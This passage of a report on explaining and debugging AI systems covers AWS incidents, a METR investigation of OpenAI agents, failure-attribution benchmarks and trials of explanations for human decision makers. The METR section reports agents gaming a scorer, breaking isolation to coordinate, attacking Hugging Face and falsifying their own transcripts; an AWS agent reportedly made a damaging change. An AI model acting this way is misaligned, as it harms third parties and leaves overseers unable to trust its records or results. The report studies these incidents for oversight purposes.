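Both accounts may be true, since someone may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have made a damaging change. In that case, removing either cause would have prevented the interruption. Amazon's explanation helps a manager decide who should have access, but it doesn't explain why the agent took such a drastic step. The newspaper also reported a second incident at AWS, a claim Amazon calls entirely false. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never published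 it.

AWS had a more serious outage two months earlier, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, so ordinary software isn't as clearly safer than AI tools as some of the coverage implied.

In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in a week, including an outage of about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that internal documents attributed the incidents to the company's use of AI, and that someone quickly deleted this explanation. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the documents' description of a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the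 cause was unrelated to AI.

By the company's account, an engineer in that case followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This is a plausible example of an interaction, since an old page that few people read may do little harm but become dangerous once a new tool uses it as a source. Whoever left the page uncorrected probably didn't expect it to affect the shop.

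Amazon may have made the deletion to hide an embarrassing cause or to correct an error in an early draft, and outsiders can't tell which without the documents and the engineers' accounts. Ginac points out that the public argument is about whether AI wrote the faulty code, while nothing in the record shows whether the engineers understood the systems they were changing. Amazon's remedies wouldn't show this either. Correcting the wiki removes one piece of bad advice, and a second reviewer may catch a mistake but may not understand the system any better.

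### What the Hugging Face investigators could learn

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

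They had the kind of records that Horizon's subpostmasters lacked. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Each transcript contained an agent's actions and its full chain of thought.

The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They could also reconstruct how the agents divided the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

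The investigators also inferred the goal that best accounts for what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would also check how they got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

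As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The attack would have baffled anyone who looked only at the scorer's code. Investigators needed the agents' messages and chains of thought to find the false assumption behind it.

A chain of thought can misrepresent an agent's reasoning, so one from a single run would be weak evidence. The investigators could compare chains of thought with the agents' messages and actions across many runs, which makes a shared misleading account less likely but doesn't rule it out. The agents had also tried to alter their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the alterations it saw were small, but successful ones are hard to detect.

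The amount of material was another problem. Three people dividing 1,300 transcripts among themselves and spending an hour on each would need almost 11 working weeks, and METR describes the transcripts as extremely long. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents that were themselves often unreliable. The program that sorted the messages was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories. The lender could face a smaller version of this problem if it used one language model to explain what another had done.

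Even messages in plain words could mislead human readers. The investigators at first thought one recurring term referred to a phase of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They never found out why so many agents stopped at the same time on 12 July.

OpenAI influenced what the investigators could see and publish. It chose the period they studied, and the data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. It could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. METR says these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report mentions it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. The investigators acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions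 about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR's account explains fairly well what the agents were trying to do, but not why OpenAI's training had produced models that would attack another company to do it. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned remedies. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations that cover such matters, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Transcripts of the agents' runs probably wouldn't be enough on their own, because they don't show how developers trained the agents.

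## Developers: interviews and fault-finding tests

Developers have an advantage over outside investigators because they can change a system and run it again. When the lender's refusals suddenly rise, its developers look for the fault. Before they replace the document reader, they want to predict which decisions will change. After a repair, they have to decide whether it removed the cause or only the symptom. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. For example, a feature attribution may show a developer that income lowered an applicant's score, but not that the document reader had misread her income.

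### What developers do with explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. They wanted help finding out why a model did badly on certain cases, removing inputs that added nothing, and noticing when new data no longer resembled the training data. One team could already measure how much each input had drifted, but wanted to know whether the model relied heavily on the inputs that had drifted.

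The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used explanations. Machine-learning engineers were the most common users, mainly to check models before release. Feature attribution was the most common method, and nobody reported using global explanations in a live system. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected, partly because the explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed.

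An explanation that conflicts with expert opinion can be useful to an engineer. If an attribution gives a lot of weight to an applicant's postcode, she can investigate whether the model has picked up a coincidence in the data. But many organisations treated expert opinion as the standard for a good explanation and tried to reduce the disagreement. A team that picks the explanation method its experts like best may hide the faults it wanted to find.

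One lender gave its loan officers attributions and judged the attributions by "completeness", which usually means that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the output being explained and a typical one. That checks the arithmetic but not whether loan officers made better decisions. The interviews also predate AI agents, and many of the organisations belonged to an association concerned with responsible AI, so they probably took more interest in explanations than most.

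Data scientists can also misread the tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists look for problems in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 more. Participants used either SHAP charts or the curves of a GAM. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. In one, they replaced some people's ages with the average, 38, as developers often do when values are missing. They did this only for people with high incomes, so the model learned that being 38 goes with earning more. One participant noticed the effect and didn't know the reason, but accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly. The chart accurately showed what the model had learned, including the clue to the fault, but the participant took it as a fact about the world.

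### Can attributions reveal a planted fault?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created image models with known faults and checked whether attributions revealed them. The methods could show that a model relied on the background of a photograph instead of the object, but they could not reliably identify training examples with wrong labels. Some methods gave nearly the same picture after the researchers randomized the upper layers of a trained network, so they would be of little help in finding faults in those layers.

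The researchers also asked 54 people to judge whether models that identify dog breeds were ready for sale. Participants saw the models' predictions together with attributions, but they relied mainly on whether the predictions were right and largely failed to identify faulty models from the attributions. This matters most when a model is right for the wrong reason, because correct predictions don't reveal the fault.

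In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and others found that attributions were much less effective when people didn't know what fault to look for. Subtle signals such as a blurred background were especially hard to find. Some attributions also suggested that a model relied on a misleading signal when it didn't. A developer who suspects that a model relies on postcode can use an attribution to test this, but she shouldn't take an unremarkable attribution as evidence that the model has no faults. Both studies used images, so they are only indirect evidence about loan data.

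### Which agent made the mistake?

An attribution covers only one model, but in a system with several components, the fault may be in another component. *Failure attribution* means identifying which component caused a failure and at which step. In research on AI agents, a step is usually one agent's turn.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a test called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

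*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure. The agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the information they needed. At step 16, another agent compared the lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and included the film just below it. The wrong answer, five instead of six, first appeared at step 19, but a developer would need to repair whatever went wrong at step 16.

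*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which can be a different step from the one the usual definition picks out. Suppose the lender's document reader misreads a payslip at step 4, and at step 7 the agent fails to make its assigned comparison of the payslip with the bank statements. By the usual definition, the document reader caused the failure, because a correct reading would have prevented it. By the paper's definition, the agent caused it, because the system could still have recovered until step 7. A developer could reasonably repair either component, or both.

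The tests below use language models to find the fault.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Claude Opus 5, short runs | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, Claude Opus 5, long runs | 82% | 36% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues' 220 failures, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA on a selection of runs | 85% | 80% |

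The results for Opus 5 come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave recent models the records of failed runs and simply asked for the faulty step. All five recent commercial models were less accurate on long runs than on short ones. The short runs in Who&When average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 28 long runs, so one run changes a result by 3.6 percentage points.

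Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 3.6 agents in the short runs and 5.7 in the long ones. A method also gets credit for naming the right agent even when it picks the wrong step. Knowing the agent could still help the lender decide which team should investigate, but that team would then have to find the mistake.

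The DeFA method first maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, then looks for suspicious steps and follows their effects. Its results come from the team that developed it. With the same language model, DeFA found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 53 per cent of the Who&When runs, compared with 18 per cent when the model read the whole record and answered at once. But DeFA came within three steps of the mistake in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent for the simpler approach. A developer who reads the steps on either side anyway may therefore gain less from DeFA than the exact-step scores suggest. However, coming within three steps is fairly easy in a run of only nine steps.

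The choice of test matters even more than the choice of method. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the error made the run fail. By reading the whole record at once, a model found the exact step where the error occurred in 18 per cent of the original runs. The same model found it in 70 per cent of a sample of the runs with inserted errors. An inserted error may stand out from an otherwise successful run, while natural failures are often messier. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another collection in which people found 841 errors in 148 runs, almost six per run, and a developer would have to work out which of them mattered.

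### When experts disagree about the cause

The labels in these tests are open to dispute. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought that starting with code was acceptable.

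In and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated language models by accepting only one answer. When they asked the models several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. This is a good reason not to treat 14 or 50 per cent as an exact measure of ability, but a model that gives several answers also has more chances to agree with an expert. Before discussion, agreement among Chen and colleagues' experts was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The labels are therefore uncertain but far from arbitrary.

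Developers can rank steps by how many analysts blame them, as In and colleagues suggest. The lender's developers could start with a step that every analyst considers wrong. Where the analysts disagree, the developers could then ask what the system was supposed to do, and may sometimes find that nobody had decided this.

Zheng and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about low scores. They trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a language model's activations, and it was much more accurate than the model's written answers. For one small model, accuracy on short runs was 48 per cent with the classifier and at most 14 per cent with the written answers. The activations may therefore contain information about the fault that doesn't appear in the answer. But the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so it may also have learned where mistakes tend to occur in this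 collection. The researchers tested the classifier only on models much smaller than the commercial ones.

### Developers who didn't write the code

Once developers have found the faulty component, they need to understand it well enough to repair it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly early-career programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without one.

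The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than people who had it do most of the work. But they chose how to use it, so they may already have been more interested in learning. The results are fairly good evidence that people can finish a task without learning how their code works. Because the quiz came immediately after a short session with a new library, it doesn't show how well experienced developers understand a system they have maintained for years with AI help.

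### Records and removal tests

Developers can diagnose a system much better if it has kept the right records. Chen and colleagues recorded each agent's inputs and outputs, along with its instructions, its tools and the design of the system. When they withheld the inputs and this background information, accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When failures, because the records contain only outputs.

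Besides the log entry "income: £27,000", the lender's developers therefore need the payslip, the instructions given to the document reader, and the version of the reader that produced the figure. If the lender has since updated the reader, running the current version on the same payslip may not reproduce the mistake.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record may fit several explanations. Developers can test these explanations by changing one part of the run and repeating it. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that changes an intermediate result and checks whether the failure disappears. When Chen and colleagues let their diagnostic program rerun the system, it found the right step in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent without reruns. The gain is small for the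 extra computation, although Chen's team tested older models than Zheng's team did.

The simplest version is a *removal test*, in which developers switch off one component and see whether the result changes. It can mislead them if two components would each have caused the failure alone. Suppose the scorecard gives an applicant 54 points and the fraud model also objects to her application:

| Components in use | Result |
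|---|---|
| Scorecard and fraud model | Refused |
| Scorecard only | Refused |
| Fraud model only | Refused |
| Neither | Approved |

Removing either component alone changes nothing, so developers who test them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. They have to remove both together to see that both do. To test the document reader, they would have to replace its output, perhaps with a figure a person has read from the payslip, because the scorecard needs an income figure.

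The agent makes such tests less certain because it may act differently on each run. If it recommends approval in 11 of 20 runs with its notes and 9 of 20 without them, the difference could easily be chance. Developers can avoid much of this variation by saving the agent's original output and rerunning only the later components, but this doesn't test the agent itself.

A correct diagnosis should also lead to a better repair. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual analysis. Because a program made the repairs, the experiment doesn't show how much the diagnoses would help a human developer.

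### A shared record

Lawrence's group proposes building systems so that these records exist from the start. In the usual design, each component is a service that keeps its data behind an interface. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* gives the example of a ride-hailing app whose pricing service fetches information about drivers and passengers. Other developers must search the service's code to find out what information it uses. In a *data-oriented architecture*, components exchange data through a shared record or visible streams, so developers can see how the components are connected without reading the code of each one. The group hopes this design will reduce intellectual debt.

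Cabrera Jojoa, in *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*, presents a software library that works this way, together with a sample record. With the lender's data, one of its records might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| ID | rec-204 | How other records refer to this one |
| Timestamp | 3 March, 10:02 | When the component produced the figure |
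| Actor | Document reader | Which component acted |
| Kind | Income figure | What sort of result this is |
| Payload | £27,000 a year | The result itself |
| Provenance | Derived from payslip-88 | Which data the component used |
| Accountability | Documents team; policy 7 | Who is responsible, and under which rule |

The scorecard's record would show that its 14 points for income came from rec-204. A developer who doubts the points can follow this link to the income figure and then to the payslip. Before she changes the document reader, she can also search in the other direction and list every score that depended on its figures, so she knows which decisions to test again.

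The sample record has no separate field for a component's version, so the lender would need to add one. Milan, a programming language that Lawrence's team developed at Amazon, is stricter and requires developers to declare a model's parameters as one of its inputs, so a change of model shows up as a change in the data.

Such a record contains the fraud model's inputs and outputs, but not why the network produced those outputs. To find out why, developers would need a post-hoc explanation or a method such as circuit tracing. The record also helps only if every component uses it. If the marketing team copies credit scores into a spreadsheet, nobody can trace their later use.

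The approach has had very little testing. Cabrera Jojoa demonstrates the library on a small grid that several simple agents explore. Using only the shared records, a program worked out which agent had caused each change and how many of its moves were redundant. No developers looked for faults in the demonstration, and it did not compare the library with an ordinary system that keeps good logs. In his lecture notes, Lawrence also proposes adding models that monitor whole chains of components, but acknowledges that this still needs testing on real problems. The best support so far is indirect. Chen and colleagues found that diagnosis improves a good deal when the records include each agent's inputs.

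### One refusal, explained to a developer

Consider again the applicant who clears her debts with one large transfer from a relative, here £6,000 from her sister. She now has 68 points, but the lender, which uses all five components, still refuses her. A developer investigating the refusal first needs the path her application took and the version of each component:

| Component and version | What it received | What it produced |
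|---|---|---|
| Agent 5.0 | Application form | A request for a payslip and bank statements |
| Document reader 2.3 | Payslip and statements | Income of £27,000, no debts, one deposit of £6,000 |
| Scorecard 4.0 | Her six inputs | 68 points, a pass |
| Fraud model 3.2 | Her bank records | A risk of 0.81, above the limit of 0.70 |
| Override rules 1.9 | Both results, her branch, two years as a customer | No rule applies |

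The path shows that the fraud model blocked the application, but not what would have changed its result. To find out, the developer reruns the application with one change at a time:

| Change | Points | Fraud risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 0.81 | Refused |
| Income corrected to £30,000 | 70 | 0.80 | Refused |
| Two deposits of £3,000 instead of one of £6,000 | 68 | 0.62 | Approved |
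| Previous fraud model, version 3.1 | 68 | 0.66 | Approved |

The document reader missed £3,000 of overtime, but correcting that mistake wouldn't have helped her. Of the changes the developer tried, splitting the deposit in two was the smallest change to the application that reversed the result. The smallest change to the system that did so was restoring the previous fraud model, so the latest update turned an approval into a refusal.

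Neither change is necessarily the right repair. A fraudster could split a deposit too, so the developer has also found a weakness in the fraud model. Restoring version 3.1 would approve this applicant, but it might also let through frauds that the lender introduced version 3.2 to catch. The developer could instead add a letter from the sister to the fraud model's inputs, if the lender can verify it. To choose between these repairs, the developer would have to run each one on past applications and count the confirmed frauds it lets through and the honest borrowers it refuses. This test would leave out most applicants in this applicant's position, because the lender never learns their outcomes.

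## Decision makers: trials of explanations in use

When an AI system refuses a loan application, the loan officer has its output, the applicant's papers and perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to accept the refusal or challenge it. Unlike a developer, she can't rerun the system with an older fraud model. Her director has to decide whether the lender should use the system at all. Researchers have run many trials with people in the officer's position, often to find out whether explanations help them reject wrong advice, but they know much less about people in the director's position.

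### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two patients without help and six with predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased for three of the six. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

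The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

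| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have undone more than half the damage or none of it. A heatmap can help a clinician notice that the model was using bones, but the clinician still had to work out that it was estimating age from them.

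Results for other medical explanations look similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmap, but the second gain wasn't significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that led people to follow any advice would also have done well.

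### Do explanations improve on the advice alone?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier trials in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every trial they list, the AI alone would have done better than the people it assisted. In one trial, on loan defaults, people using the model scored 0.68 on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the model alone scored 1.

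Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the recommendation.

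On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words the recommendation was based on reached 88 per cent.

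These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an AI judges 42 out of 50 reviews correctly (84 per cent) and eight incorrectly. If an explanation raised people's accuracy by 1 percentage point on the 42 and lowered it by 5 points on the eight, they would gain 0.42 of a correct answer and lose 0.40. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but people would follow more of the AI's mistakes. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy could fail to notice that it was refusing more honest applicants.

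On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, which a loan officer rarely does.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary.

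| People using AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| People or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying them. That suggestion goes a little far, because results varied enormously between experiments, and explanations that help with one task and do harm in another would average out to no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

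Their finding about relative skill is more useful to a lender. In one experiment they discuss, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but people using the AI reached only 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, teaching loan officers to recognise fraud may improve their use of the fraud model more than explaining the model would.

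### Thinking before seeing the advice

Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. The researchers therefore tested ways to make people think before accepting the AI's advice.

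They analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75 per cent of the meals. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. These are the results for finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

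| How people saw the advice | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% |
| After a click, a wait or their own choice | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and people did best without AI on the meals where its advice was wrong. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same whether people saw the advice immediately (56 per cent) or had to think first (57 per cent). These figures imply that people who had to think first were somewhat less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67 per cent, compared with 72). A lender might therefore want to make its officers think first only in the kinds of case where the system is often wrong.

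The trial shows that people can miss a mistake even when an explanation reveals it. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's mistakes always came from failing to recognise the one with the most carbohydrate. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed the omission. The trial doesn't show that explanations cause over-reliance, because nobody saw the advice without an explanation.

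Forced thinking may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the complete task, including the replacement, rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

### What child-welfare workers ask for

Most experiments on human-AI interaction use isolated tasks in laboratories or on crowdsourcing websites, as *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out. People who decide real cases have other sources of information, and managers who may question their decisions.

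In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls from teachers, relatives and others who suspect that someone is mistreating a child. Since 2016, a model has used hundreds of facts from public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be placed outside the home within two years. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department says staff can use their discretion and make more than 80 such decisions a day. But a supervisor who wants to close a case with a score of 18 or more must use an override procedure.

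Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers decided how far to rely on the model's score partly by using information about the family that the model didn't have. They also felt pressure from their organisation over how they used the score. The score was also difficult to use because the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, while workers have to decide whether the current report needs investigating.

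For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), the same team showed 12 of the county's screeners and supervisors ideas for redesigning the tool. Workers had said they received little training or information about how the model works. They welcomed designs that would help them understand it, give them more control or let them send feedback. But they were uncomfortable with some common forms of explanation, such as comparing a family with similar past cases, because they questioned whether other families' histories should influence a decision about the current one.

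Even without explanations, workers seem to have corrected some of the model's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied decisions made when the county's tool had shown erroneous scores. According to Kawakami and colleagues' summary, workers as a group were able to compensate for them. The workers' screen showed only a number, but they also had the caller's account and the family's records. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) thought a ten-year-old prison term was irrelevant to a family's situation today.

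An explanation also has to fit into the time available. In a Colorado county described in *Sibyl* (2021), a team of screeners reached each decision after one or two minutes of discussion, which is too little time to study a long list of attributions.

### Popular explanations and better decisions

People often like explanations that don't improve their decisions. In a trial by Bansal and colleagues, one group judged beer reviews with the help of an AI and saw key phrases highlighted by a researcher. In this group, 70 per cent called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence, but the group was not significantly more accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' trial, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A lender that asked its loan officers which explanation they preferred could easily choose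 one that doesn't improve their decisions.

However, not all the explanations in these trials increased over-reliance. Heatmaps didn't make the clinicians follow the biased model more, and the book-review explanations seem to have helped people reject bad advice. The trials also mostly tested highlighted words and heatmaps, whereas the child-welfare workers wanted to know what the model had left out and how to take account of it. The failure of heatmaps is only weak evidence that this other kind of information would fail too.

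### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Some explanations let people check an answer with less work than producing it themselves. Suppose the lender's document reader reports an income of £27,000. If it also highlights the payslip line it used, the officer can check the figure in a few seconds and may notice overtime pay on the line below. But if the fraud model attributes 40 per cent of its score to "account activity", she can't tell whether that is reasonable without reading the bank statements and judging the risk of fraud herself.

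Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, write that many explanation systems have had no measurable effect partly because their explanations were hard to verify, told people what they could already guess, or gave them information they couldn't use. Language models make explanations harder to verify because they write plausibly even when they are wrong. When ChatGPT summarised one of Ehsan and Riedl's own papers, they immediately noticed that it had invented the authors' names. But the summary also described a framework with three dimensions when the paper had two, and the paper's first author almost missed that mistake.

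They recommend breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily, and report that challenging a language model in this way helped people tell which answers to trust. In the loan case, an officer might ask the agent which document and page show that the applicant has no debts. She could check that answer more easily than a paragraph of assurances that the applicant's finances are sound.

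People in the meal experiment rarely used the easy check they had, so this approach could fail in the same way. An easy check probably works best when someone has to complete it before going on, for example by ticking the payslip line that shows the income.

Trials of language-model explanations in real decisions are scarce. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's output, but Bansal and colleagues caution that these results can be misleading about how well people will decide. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* had 50 American doctors watch a video of a patient with chest pain and make plans for the patient, using recommendations from an AI system. The researchers randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. The trial tests whether the advice affects racial or gender bias,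 but not whether explaining the advice adds anything. Similarly, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compares decisions made with and without a risk-scoring tool, so it measures the effect of the tool as a whole.

### Knowing when the system fails

Knowing when the fraud model is usually wrong may help an officer more than knowing its reasons in one case. Ehsan and Riedl compare such knowledge to a map of where the Wi-Fi is weak in a house. People can use the map to decide where to sit, even though it doesn't explain how Wi-Fi works.

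They also suggest showing people what their colleagues did with similar advice, and why. In their example, a salesman follows an AI's suggested price and loses the customer, although the AI had listed the factors behind it. He might have hesitated if he had known that 65 per cent of his colleagues had rejected its prices, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of the pandemic. They report that users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare found this kind of information helpful for judging how far to trust an AI. However, an officer who copies colleagues may repeat their mistakes.

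A confidence score is the simplest warning of possible failure, but the evidence for it is mixed. It did as well as explanations in Bansal's trial. In Buçinca's trial, telling people when the AI's confidence was low made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit across experiments. A model can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. An error rate for a recognisable type of case, such as large deposits from relatives, may be easier to use because the officer knows what to look for, but it hasn't been tested enough in workplaces to be sure.

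### Is tested performance enough?

Some writers favour testing AI systems over explaining them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments that work in trials without knowing how they work, and should judge AI the same way. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

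In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) adds that a model can be useful long before anyone can explain it. Explanations also take money to develop and run, and time to read. He notes that people who use media recommendations or search suggestions rarely want explanations, but he accepts that explanation is key where errors have serious consequences, as in diagnosing disease.

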